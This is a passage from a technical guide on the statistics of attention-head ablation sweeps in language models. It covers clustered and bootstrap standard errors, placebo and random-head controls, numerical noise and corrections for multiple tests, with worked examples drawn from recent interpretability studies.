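All heads share the same inputs, so their errors are correlated. If the sample includes a few documents on which the whole model is fragile, many effects will be overestimated together. Take two heads with effects of 0.05 and 0.03 nats, each with a standard error of 0.01. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.02 would have a standard error of 0.014, making it 1.4 standard errors from zero. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.0063, and the difference is 3.2 standard errors from zero. Resampling separately for each head would remove that correlation and give a standard error of 0.014 in both cases. With the code above, the researcher can subtract one column of E from another and take the standard deviation of the result, or count how often a head ranks in the top five.

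Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, use paired cluster-bootstrap tests to study head ablation in models that accept text, images, audio and video. They ablated sets of heads on examples not used to select those heads, and measured how much more accuracy fell than when they ablated random heads from the same layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ablating a set of 14 heads produced additional drops of 4.0 to 22.3 points on eight benchmarks. Four of the eight drops were significant after a correction for multiple tests, so at least one drop of 8 points or more was not. The effect of a single typical head would be far harder to detect on benchmarks of that size.

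### Choosing the cluster

The right cluster is the unit that would be sampled anew if someone repeated the study with fresh material. For ordinary text, that unit is the document. For medical records, it is the patient, because several notes may come from one patient and a repeat would recruit new patients. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

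Choosing the unit is harder when prompts are built from templates, because the choice depends on the claim. Suppose a study fills three sentence templates with 1,000 random pairs of names. If the claim is about those three templates only, then only the names are random, and the prompt can serve as the unit. If the claim is that a head matters for the task in general, the templates are a sample from all the ways to phrase the task, and the study has three clusters.

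*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) provides evidence that this distinction matters. A circuit is a subset of a model's edges that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, which involves choosing a singular or plural verb, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The paper reports that circuits also depend on the template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks. Its scores use gradients to approximate the effects of edges, not whole heads. Still, if different templates use largely different edges, we learn little about the task as a whole from a thousand more prompts in the same template. Clustering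 by template includes the variation between templates in the standard error.

A claim about one published model doesn't require clustering by random seed, because there is only one such model. But if the claim is about models trained in a certain way, each training run is one observation, no matter how many inputs the researcher tests on it. Head 3 of layer 5 in one run has no particular counterpart in another, so comparisons across runs have to use a summary, such as the share of heads whose effect exceeds a threshold.

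Data can often be clustered at several levels, for instance when prompts come from documents and documents come from websites. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that if clusters are too fine, tests produce far too many false positives, and the problem gets worse as the sample grows while the number of clusters stays fixed. If clusters are too coarse, tests lose power, and with few clusters they can also produce somewhat too many false positives. They compare two rules of thumb, which are to use the coarsest feasible level or the level that gives the largest standard error. They consider the second safer when there are few coarse clusters, although it lowers power. In a sweep, it makes sense to choose one level for all heads so that they are measured against the same standard, for instance by comparing the median standard error across heads at each level.

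Clusters can also cross. If every template appears with every pair of names, prompts with the same template are related, and so are prompts with the same names. The squared standard error is then

SE² = SE_template² + SE_names² − SE_both²,

where the last term treats each combination of template and names as its own cluster and prevents double counting. The subtraction occasionally produces a negative number. MacKinnon and colleagues mention leaving out the last term as one solution, which gives a larger standard error.

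Resample ablation can add another grouping of the test inputs that crosses the grouping by document. If 50 replacement inputs are used for 1,000 test inputs, all test inputs with the same replacement share a source of variation, even when they come from different documents. If the entire study uses a single replacement, the researcher can't calculate from the test inputs how much the effects depend on it, and has to repeat the sweep with other replacements.

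### Few clusters, a dominant template and heavy tails

The cluster-robust formula estimates a variance from G totals. With few clusters, the estimate is imprecise and tends to be too small, so comparing the ratio with a normal distribution makes the test too lenient. A common remedy is to use a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a 5% cutoff of 1.98 with 100 clusters, 2.26 with ten and 2.78 with five.

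MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend routine use of the wild cluster bootstrap, which often works better when clusters are few or uneven. To test whether a mean is zero, the usual version repeatedly flips the signs of all the differences in randomly chosen clusters and recomputes the ratio. The p-value is the share of sign patterns that give a ratio at least as far from zero as the real one. Five templates are too few to support precise claims about a task with any statistical method. In this test, five clusters have only 32 sign patterns, and the real pattern and its mirror image always count, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. With ten clusters the minimum is 0.002, which is still too large to pass the strictest corrections for testing 144 heads.

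Having clusters of very unequal size can be worse than having few clusters. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from ten templates, with 910 from one template and ten from each of the others, and most of the variation is between templates. The first template almost entirely determines the overall mean, so the study has the precision of about 1.2 equally weighted templates. But the cluster-robust formula uses each template's distance from the overall mean, and that distance is small for the dominant template. The formula therefore gives a standard error about a ninth of the true one. The cluster bootstrap would at least reveal a problem, because about 35% of its draws would omit the dominant template and a plot of the draws would show two separate humps.

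A simple check is to drop one cluster at a time and recompute every effect. If one template changes an effect a lot, the published number is mostly a statement about that template. The same values yield another standard error, the cluster jackknife:

SE_jack(h)² = (G−1)/G × Σ_g [d̄₍₋g₎(h) − d̄(h)]²,

where d̄₍₋g₎(h) is the effect without cluster g. It equals the cluster-robust error when all clusters are the same size. When they differ, MacKinnon and colleagues report that tests based on the jackknife are typically the most reliable of the three variants they compare. An alternative is to average within each template first and then give every template equal weight. This makes the error easier to estimate but changes the effect into an average over templates, so the researcher should decide on it before looking at the results. Moderate differences in size are harmless: the guide expects good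 results from, say, 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations.

The third difficulty is heavy tails. In the earlier example, one of 100 inputs shows a 13-nat drop. If the other 99 differences are zero, the mean and the standard error are both 0.13 nats, so their ratio is exactly 1. The ratio would be the same for an outlier of any size. One extreme input therefore can't make a head significant by itself, but it can hide a small, consistent effect on the other 99.

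Extreme inputs are more dangerous when the sample misses them. If a head prevents a large error on one input in 100, a sample of 100 will contain no such input 37% of the time. The head's estimated effect and standard error will then both be small, with no sign in the data that anything is wrong. A larger sample helps, and so does a metric less sensitive to rare large drops. If the researcher cares about the rare errors, a median or trimmed mean would be a mistake, because both discard them.

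Some heavy tails come from the metric alone. Wu and colleagues examined a score called unfaithfulness, which compares a circuit's behaviour with the full model's by dividing one by the other, with zero as a perfect score. For one template, most prompts scored low but one reached about 20. That prompt's score was 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. The extreme scores occurred mainly where the full model's behaviour was close to zero, so the division made small discrepancies large. They call this sample-wise variance and consider it largely benign. The same thing would happen in a sweep that expressed each difference as a percentage of that input's baseline. A researcher who wants a percentage should divide the mean difference by the mean baseline, and repeat that division inside each bootstrap draw to get its standard error.

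### How much effects vary between inputs

Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, and found that an edge's effect often has a standard deviation of about half its mean. For each edge and input, they replaced the value passing along the edge with its value on a corrupted version of the prompt, and recorded the change in the output. They did this for the task of supplying a name and for Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt.

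They then compared these exact effects with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient of the metric. The standard deviation of the approximate effects was often larger than their mean. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio is low for any given edge, which makes finding stable circuits from a finite sample precarious.

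That conclusion is right for a single input but too strong for a mean, because the spread across inputs is not the standard error. Even with a standard deviation twice the mean, 400 independent inputs give an effect-to-standard-error ratio of 10. Clustering lowers this ratio, since n must first be divided by the design effect, but a spread as large as the mean is not a serious problem for a study of ordinary size. Bias is a greater problem with the approximation. Its mean was generally lower than that of the exact effects, and using more inputs makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

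Edges are also much smaller units than heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this analysis and only 144 heads. Ablating a head changes everything it passes on, and some of those contributions help while others hurt, so the result for edges doesn't show how variable a head's effect is. For heads in the bulk, the standard deviation can be many times the mean. The head in the first section, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats and a mean of 0.03. For such a head, a researcher needs about 350 independent inputs to expect a mean 2.8 times its standard error, or about 1,700 inputs with the design effect of 4.8 from the earlier example.

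Méloux and colleagues also tested how much the selected circuit changes under resampling. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets, ran the whole discovery procedure on each, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an index of 0.33 on Greater-Than, while GPT-2 small had 0.67 on the name task and 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, where the method generally selected a single edge. The paper tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

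The average index was 0.56 with bootstrap samples and 0.79 with newly generated datasets. A bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples, so the two figures should be similar. The circuits' error rates also differed. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the circuit disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap condition and 15% with new data. The two conditions probably differed in more than the random draw, so 0.56 is not a clean measure of sampling noise.

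Wu and colleagues found that stability also depends on how edges are scored. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits separately for each template. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in an edge's value. Their variant, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the edge's value during that step. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were comparably faithful. Some of the instability under resampling therefore came from the scoring method, and more data would not necessarily remove it.

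Selecting a circuit also amplifies small errors. An edge just above the cutoff in one sample may be just below it in the next, although its estimated effect has hardly changed. Similarly, if the fifth and sixth heads in a sweep have effects of 0.101 and 0.099 nats with standard errors of 0.01, they will often swap ranks, changing the "top five heads" even though each effect is about ten standard errors from zero. The bootstrap table E shows how often this happens. Reporting that frequency beside each head's standard error lets readers distinguish an uncertain rank from an uncertain effect.

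## Finding the noise floor with placebo and control interventions

Even with a correct standard error for every head, a researcher who wants to know whether an effect is "something" has to choose what nothing would look like. There are at least four reasonable choices:

| Reference level | How to obtain it | What an effect beyond it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Standard error of the paired differences | The head's mean effect on such inputs is not zero |
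| Numerical noise | Repeated runs with nothing ablated | The change in the output is more than rounding |
| Placebo | The same ablation and metric where the claimed behaviour is absent | The effect has to do with that behaviour |
| Random heads | The same measurement on randomly chosen heads | The head is unusual among the model's heads |

A head can pass one of these tests and fail another. If ablating a head hurts the model equally on every kind of text, the head's effect may be 20 standard errors from zero but no larger than its placebo effect. If most heads in a model have similar effects, each effect may be clearly different from zero but not from the effect of a randomly chosen head.

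### The pattern that pure sampling noise would give

If no head has a true effect and the standard errors are correct, the ratios of estimated effect to standard error roughly follow a standard normal distribution. Half of them then lie within 0.67 of zero, and 4.6% lie more than 2 from zero, which is about 7 of 144 heads or 73 of 1,600. The last column below shows the same 144 heads when the standard errors are 2.2 times too small, as in the earlier example that ignored documents.

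| Absolute ratio above | Share of heads | Of 144 heads | Of 1,600 heads | Of 144 heads, standard errors too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 72 | 800 | 109 |
| 1 | 32% | 46 | 508 | 93 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 7 | 73 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.4 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

A plot makes the comparison easier than a table. Sort the absolute ratios of all H heads from smallest to largest, and plot the k-th of them against

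Φ⁻¹( ½ + ½ (k − ½)/H ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is roughly the value that pure noise would put in that place. Pure noise gives points along the diagonal. If a few heads matter and the rest do nothing measurable, the points follow the diagonal for most of its length and then rise steeply at the right-hand end.

Often the whole line is steeper than the diagonal, which has two very different explanations. The standard errors may be 2.2 times too small, which multiplies every ratio by 2.2 and raises the median absolute ratio to about 1.5 even though most heads have no effect. The plot looks the same if the standard errors are correct and nearly every head has a real effect, drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1.95 standard errors.

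More data can distinguish real effects from underestimated standard errors. If the effects are real, using four times as many documents doubles their size relative to their standard errors, and the median absolute ratio of estimated effect to standard error rises from 1.5 to about 2.7. If the standard errors are too small by a constant factor, the median stays at 1.5.

Another check takes less compute because it needs no further runs of the model. It flips the signs of whole documents at random, as in the wild cluster bootstrap, and recomputes every head's effect, standard error and ratio. The flipped data have no effect on average but keep the dependence between tokens of one document. With correct standard errors, the median absolute ratio should be near 0.67, while standard errors that ignore documents will again give about 1.5. All heads must get the same signs, for the same reason that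 they share one draw in the cluster bootstrap. Repeating the flip a thousand times gives a band around the diagonal that allows for the correlation between the heads' errors. The check cannot detect dependence wider than the unit it flips, so it should flip whole templates if templates may be the true clusters.

Having few clusters also makes noise look like signal. With five templates, the ratios follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom at best, and about 12% of ineffective heads, or 17 of 144, have a ratio beyond ±2. The reference line in the plot should come from that t distribution.

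### Rounding errors

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that adding numbers in a different order causes larger rounding errors in formats that keep fewer digits. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the consequences in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size moved the models' internal vectors by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length. In fp16, which keeps three more binary digits, the movement was about an eighth as large. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9% of the vectors at the end of the prompt were identical to the last bit for two of the models. The third model's vectors differed by less than one part in a million.

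Such errors matter most in sweeps scored by accuracy. In bf16, changing the batch size altered the most likely next token for 2.1% of Khatri's texts, so about four answers in a sweep of 200 similar texts could change with no head ablated. No token changed in 32-bit arithmetic. fp16 is more precise than bf16 but covers a narrower range of values, and one of the three models exceeded that range and produced invalid numbers.

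*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) reports the noise in a continuous metric from a sweep of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 1,600 heads in 40 layers. The metric had a standard deviation of 0.046 nats across six identical forward passes. According to Thinking Machines' account, identical passes should agree exactly, but some software routines in Saha Roy's setup were not deterministic.

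Saha Roy treats single-input effects below about 0.14 nats, or three standard deviations of 0.046 nats, as indistinguishable from zero. On each of ten test inputs, between 71 and 397 heads had effects above this threshold. The threshold is a little too low, because an effect is the difference between two passes. If their errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.046 × √2, or 0.065 nats, so 0.14 nats is only 2.15 standard deviations. Rounding alone would then put about 50 of 1,600 heads over the threshold, which could account for most of the 71 but not for the 397. The 0.046 figure is also a rough estimate, with an error of around 30%, because it comes from only six passes.

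Averaging over inputs greatly reduces the effect of rounding. The same 0.065 nats, averaged over 2,000 independent inputs, adds about 0.0015 nats to the error of the mean. Khatri's results support treating the errors as independent, because the vectors moved no further between batch sizes of 4 and 16 than between 4 and 8, which suggests that changing the batch size produces new rounding noise rather than a steady drift. The ordinary standard error already includes this noise, since it is present in every difference d(h,i).

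The intact and ablated runs should use the same precision, batch size and input order. If all heads are compared with a single intact run, its rounding error shifts all their measured effects on that input together, so it helps to average several intact runs. Repeating the earlier check during the sweep, by replacing a head's output with its own value, shows how much noise remains.

### A placebo: ablating heads where nothing is decided

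Saha Roy's main use of the sweep was to find the heads behind a medical decision. Qwen3-14B reads a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasons in text, and writes down the codes that apply. Each code begins with a letter for a broad clinical area, so the model chooses the area when it writes that one token. The metric is the margin by which the model prefers the letter it wrote:

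margin = logit(chosen letter) − log Σ exp(logit of each other letter),

where the sum runs over the other letters that can begin a code. Saha Roy replaced a head's output at that position with its average over the prompt and the reasoning, and recorded how much the margin fell. The data were 2,064 such letters in 100 pieces of reasoning, or traces.

The placebo repeats the procedure at positions where the model is not choosing a code. Saha Roy picked 20 random positions in the ordinary prose of each trace, at least eight tokens from any code, and treated a randomly drawn letter as the "chosen" one. The median margin was +6.0 nats at the real decisions and −5.0 at the placebo positions, where any letter was unlikely and the one drawn was even less likely.

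A t-test on each head's 100 trace means compared the head's average effect with zero, and a standard correction kept the false discovery rate at 5%. If ablation had no effect on these margins, almost no heads should have shown a significant effect. But 309 heads had significant positive effects and 282 had significant negative ones, together 37% of the model's heads. The 16 largest placebo effects averaged 0.16 nats, compared with 0.26 nats for the 16 largest at the real decisions.

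In each trace, Saha Roy then subtracted each head's mean placebo effect from its mean effect at the decisions. To test the subtraction, Saha Roy compared one half of the placebo positions with the other and found no heads with a significant difference in either direction.

That result also helps explain the 591 placebo discoveries. If the standard errors had been far too small, the comparison between halves should also have produced false discoveries. It produced none, so the placebo effects are probably stable properties of the heads in this setting. They may still depend on the prompt, because all 100 traces used the same code list in the same order, and anything the list adds to a head's effect in every trace would cancel when the halves are compared.

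### Generic effects and the task-specific zero

A head can affect the margin without carrying any information about the diagnosis. Saha Roy attributes this to some heads sharpening or flattening the model's preferences among letters in general. Such a head changes nearly every letter margin, wherever the researcher measures it.

"No effect" can therefore mean two things. A head is at a statistical zero if its measured effect is indistinguishable from zero, and at a task-specific zero if its effect at the decision is no different from its effect at a suitable placebo. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.16 nats at both, each with a standard error of 0.01. It is 16 standard errors from a statistical zero, but it is at a task-specific zero because the difference between its two effects is zero, with a standard error of about 0.014. The 0.16 nats should matter to anyone who plans to delete the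 head, but the head should not count as part of an explanation of how the model picks a diagnosis.

Most heads still had an effect after the placebo was subtracted. At the decisions, 429 heads had a positive corrected effect and 546 had a negative one, so 61% of the model's heads passed the test. Many of these effects were small. Only 289 heads had a positive corrected effect above 0.004 nats, a threshold chosen because 95% of the differences between placebo halves fell below it, so at least 140 of the 429 did not exceed it. An effect of 0.004 nats changes the odds of the chosen letter by 0.4%. Of the 289 heads, 92 accounted for 80% of the total effect, and Saha Roy concluded from this that sparsity in this model is a matter of effect size.

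It is less clear that the subtraction removes generic effects from these counts. A head that widens the gap between two letters' scores by 2% might turn a margin of 6.00 nats into 6.12 at a decision, an effect of +0.12. At a placebo position, it would turn −5.00 into −5.10, an effect of −0.10. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.22 nats, nearly twice the uncorrected effect, even though the head's effect is not specific to diagnoses. Comparing the placebo halves cannot detect this, because the margins in both halves are mostly negative.

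It is unclear whether many heads behave this way. The ranking of heads at the decisions correlated at −0.24 with the ranking at the placebo positions, which is compatible with effects that change sign. The subtraction hardly affected the most important heads, since the top ten kept their ranks. The counts of 429 and 546 are more easily distorted because they include so many small effects.

Generic effects also appeared when Saha Roy ablated groups of heads. Ablating the eight heads with the most negative corrected effects raised the margin at the decisions by 36%, as expected if those heads push the model toward other letters. Ablating the 40 most negative reduced the margin by 89%. Saha Roy attributes the reversal to heads with large generic effects, which the larger group included.

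### Which of these effects are exact

Most of the individual effects behind the counts were estimated from gradients rather than measured by ablation, including 97% of those at a typical decision and 98% at a typical placebo position. Ablating 1,600 heads at every position would have taken a lot of compute, so the study applied the same kind of gradient approximation as edge attribution patching to heads. Saha Roy then ablated the heads with the largest estimates, on average 48 per decision and 26 per placebo position.

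The estimates also had a flaw, which Saha Roy discloses. The code cut the gradient at every attention layer, so the estimates covered only the direct path from a head to the output and missed any effect through later heads. When tested against real ablations of all 1,600 heads at ten decisions in one trace, the estimates had a correlation of 0.36 with the exact effects, which rose to 0.84 once the fault was repaired. On the first 50 traces, the faulty and repaired methods shared 33 of their top 40 heads for the choice of letter.

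So the 309 and 282 placebo discoveries are mostly heads whose direct path moves the margin consistently according to the gradient. No one has measured exact ablation effects for all 591. Gradient estimates don't involve subtracting two noisy forward passes, so they can agree closely across traces and still be wrong about the size of the effect. A full placebo sweep with real ablations could find more heads or fewer.

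The results for whole sets of heads are better supported. Saha Roy ablated the eight top-ranked heads together, using real interventions, which removed 62% of the margin in the median trace.

### Choosing a placebo

A good placebo differs from the real measurement only in the property the claim is about. Saha Roy's prose positions differ from the decision positions in several ways, including the size and sign of the margin. Positions with a similar margin where the model writes a letter for an unrelated reason would be a closer match, if the text contains enough of them.

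Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, uses closely matched controls to study single neurons, not heads, in a model trained on program code. To find neurons that respond to a Python construct such as the "for" loop, Wilam generated programs that contain the loop and others in which the word "for" appears in a comment, a string or a name. The two sets have similar surrounding code, and subtracting one set's average response from the other's removes the response to the word itself. The equivalent for a head sweep would be to ablate every head on both sets and test the difference between the effects.

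Wilam also requires two checks to pass before any result is interpreted. The first shuffles the labels of the two sets many times, and the real difference must exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled differences. The second compares two halves of the same set, which should show no difference. The noise unit comes from generating the whole collection of programs twice, but both versions reuse the same basic program structures, so it reflects only variation in the surrounding code. A head sweep that draws new names for old templates has the same limitation.

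Running a placebo early can show that a method is flawed. Before the ablation study, Saha Roy scored heads by how closely their outputs pointed in the direction of the correct codes, but abandoned this method after a placebo test. With no true relation in the data, the method still selected at least one head in all 800 trials. Every head had its own stable alignment with any fixed direction, so testing whether the alignment differed from zero was bound to give a positive result.

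### Untrained networks

Another control is to apply the same method to an untrained network, which lacks the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more broadly that if a method gives a plausible finding on a network with random weights, the same finding on a trained network is weak evidence that training produced the mechanism. Correcting for multiple tests is enough to remove the chance correlations in the paper's example with film reviews, but it does not help when an effect really is larger than chance in the untrained network too.

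The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal vectors. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none of the layers was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. This happens because the words themselves carry much of the information, and enough of it remains after passing through random layers for a probe to find. In Pythia-160M, however, the later layers represented the locations of places clearly better than random layers did.

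The same argument applies to ablation. A head in a random network also adds a vector to the residual stream, so the mean effect of ablating it is very unlikely to be exactly zero. With enough inputs, some heads would have mean effects many standard errors from zero even though the network has learned nothing. A test against sampling noise would correctly detect these effects, but they would not show that a head has learned a function.

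To use this reference level, a researcher reruns the sweep on several networks with the same architecture and random weights, then compares a summary such as the median absolute effect with that of the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists milder versions that keep more of the trained network: random weights in a single block, random rotations of the internal vectors, shuffled labels and checkpoints from early in training. Each tests a different claim. For example, a comparison with a half-trained checkpoint shows whether an effect arose late in training. The paper describes beating a random network as a low bar.

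### Random heads are not a zero

Comparisons with random heads are easy to misread because a randomly chosen head is still a trained part of the model, and ablating it can do real damage. Huang's random sets and layer-matched sets, for instance, had mean effects of 0.029 and 0.051 nats. A head with a larger effect than random heads is unusual, but the random heads may still have an effect.

The damage from ablating random heads depends heavily on the model and on how many heads are ablated. In Saha Roy's study, ablating eight random heads removed about 0% of the margin in the median trace, and ablating 100 removed 9%. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated much larger shares of the heads in several models to find which ones let the models exploit repeated text. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets as large as the group under study destroyed 63.5% of this ability, and ablating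 random sets matched by layer destroyed 97.1%.

In Pythia-2.8B, the random and layer-matched controls gave opposite results. Ablating the group under study, 443 of the 1,024 heads, destroyed 97.1% of the ability. Ablating a random set of the same size from the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%. Ablating the layer-matched set destroyed 90.5%, but that set is useless as a comparison because 222 of its heads came from the group itself. The group filled more than half of 17 layers, which left too few other heads in those layers to match it.

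Ablating random sets of heads can even do more damage than ablating the heads a researcher picked. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Ablating up to 50 heads that seemed to track gene regulation caused no significant loss of performance, while ablating random heads did. Using the effect of ablating random heads as the zero point would have made the selected heads look harmful to the model.

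Matching controls more closely often shrinks the apparent effect. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested a head of the language model Gemma 4 31B after adapting the model to other kinds of data. Ablating it did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with outputs of similar size, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similarly large output matrices. In a simulated walking task, ablating any one of four heads of interest lowered the score by 6 to 25 points, and ablating control heads lowered it by 20 to 25. The paper had predicted no difference between the two groups on this task. Looking only at the difference from controls would miss the effect that each of the four heads had on the score.

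Comparing a single head with random heads shows only how it ranks among them. The top 5% of heads always beat the other 95%, whether the sweep contains strong signals or pure noise. The number of heads that "beat random heads" is therefore no evidence about how many have an effect.

### How many control draws are enough

When a researcher compares a set of heads with B random sets, the p-value is

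p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the observed set as one of the possible draws. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the test is then valid for any number of draws B, but p cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). That minimum is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) used random sets as a control in five models and averaged over five draws in each. With five draws, the p-value in any one model could not be below 1/6, or 0.17, even if the selected set beat all five.

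Twenty draws are technically enough for the usual 5% threshold, but they give only a crude estimate of the p-value. If the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of 0.022 with 100 draws and 0.007 with 1,000. Extra draws take almost no compute when they reuse single-head effects, as in Huang's study, but they take a lot if the heads in each set have to be ablated together.

Saha Roy's abandoned method shows how much the number of random draws can matter. In a test that was supposed to succeed, 73 of 100 traces passed when compared with 20 random draws, but only 44 passed when compared with 200. A rule such as "beat every draw" would produce this drop, because each additional draw is another chance to fail.

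Testing every head separately requires far more draws. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among 144 heads requires p-values below 0.00035, and therefore at least 2,879 draws. For 1,600 heads, the minimum is 31,999. Leaving out the added 1 can produce false positives, because a head whose samples all fall on the same side of zero can then get a p-value of exactly zero, which passes any correction. When Saha Roy computed p-values this way from 1,000 bootstrap samples on pure noise, 13 heads passed the usual correction. Saha Roy instead used t-tests across traces, which can give very small p-values without resampling.

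The number of heads in a model can limit how small the p-value can get. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are about 481 million ways to choose five of them, which is more than enough random draws for a test of five heads. But a single head has only 11 others in its layer. Even if its effect is larger than all of theirs, its layer-matched p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, and collecting more inputs can't lower it.

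## Counting the heads whose effect differs from zero

A sweep with correct standard errors ends in one effect-to-standard-error ratio per head, and the obvious count is the number of ratios beyond some cutoff. The cutoff has to allow for the number of heads tested, and the usual corrections do this with p-values. For a head with ratio z,

p = 2 (1 − Φ(|z|)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the probability that a head with no true effect would give a ratio at least that far from zero. With few clusters, the t distribution replaces the normal, and the replacement matters more in a sweep than in a single test because strict cutoffs lie far out in the tail. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among 144 heads (the Bonferroni correction) requires a ratio beyond 3.6 under the normal distribution, but beyond 5 with ten clusters.

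### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Bonferroni's rule limits the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive among all the tests. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gives the same protection with cutoffs that relax as heads pass:

1. Sort the p-values of all m heads from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, where α is the error rate, usually 5%. If it is no larger than the cutoff, count the head.
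3. Compare the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its cutoff. That head and all later ones do not count.

Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better than Bonferroni's because it never finds fewer effects. The gain in a sweep of attention heads is rarely large, since the p-value cutoff rises slowly. After ten of 144 heads have passed, it has risen only from 0.00035 to 0.00037.

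Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting a different quantity, the expected share of false positives among the heads that count. If no head has an effect, this share equals the familywise error rate, and otherwise it is smaller, so the procedure can afford looser cutoffs:

1. Sort the p-values as before.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × q, where q is the false discovery rate the researcher accepts.
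3. Count the first k heads, including any that missed their own cutoff along the way.

Take ten heads, with α and q both 5%. The three largest p-values, 0.21, 0.48 and 0.83, pass nothing. The others are:

| Head | p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
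| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.046 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

Seven heads pass the uncorrected 5% test. Five pass with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, two with Holm, and one with Bonferroni. The head with the fourth-smallest p-value misses its Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff, but it is still included because the head with the fifth-smallest p-value meets its own.

Holm suits a study that will build on each head it names, for example by explaining what head 3 of layer 5 does. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a count, or a shortlist for further tests. If it yields 100 heads at q = 5%, about five are likely to be false, and the result doesn't show which ones. The rate applies only to the whole list, so a researcher who keeps just the discoveries in the last layer no longer knows what share of those are false.

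### Which tests to correct for

Both procedures need m, the number of tests. When counting heads, m is the number of heads in the sweep, including any the researcher stopped studying. Recent studies often correct over something else. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 18 tests, one for each combination of six models and three kinds of intervention, and 14 of them pass. That correction suits a claim about those 18 interventions, but it doesn't show how many individual heads have an effect. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) corrects within each family of tests and acknowledges that its older results lack full coverage.

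Under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, adding tests to the family can make it easier for a result to count as significant. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* pooled 95 p-values from all its analyses, and 63 were significant, so any p-value up to about 0.033 (63/95 × 0.05) qualified. The study had 13 ablation conditions, most of which had effects indistinguishable from zero. If these 13 had been corrected separately, one of them could have needed a p-value below 0.004 (0.05/13) to qualify.

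A researcher can also legitimately reduce m by choosing which heads to test without looking at their effects. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by where they attend, ablated only the top 32, and chose eight of those by the lower end of a bootstrap interval. It then confirmed the eight against matched controls on 256 separate prompts. Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.0016 for 32 tests and 0.00006 for 784, so the screening makes effects among the 32 much easier to detect. However, the other 752 heads remain unmeasured, so this design can't establish how many heads have an effect.

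### Correlated errors

Holm's guarantee still holds when shared inputs make the heads' errors correlated. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that a stepwise method needs no assumptions about the joint distribution of the tests beyond those its single steps need, and the Bonferroni correction, which Holm's method uses at each step, needs none.

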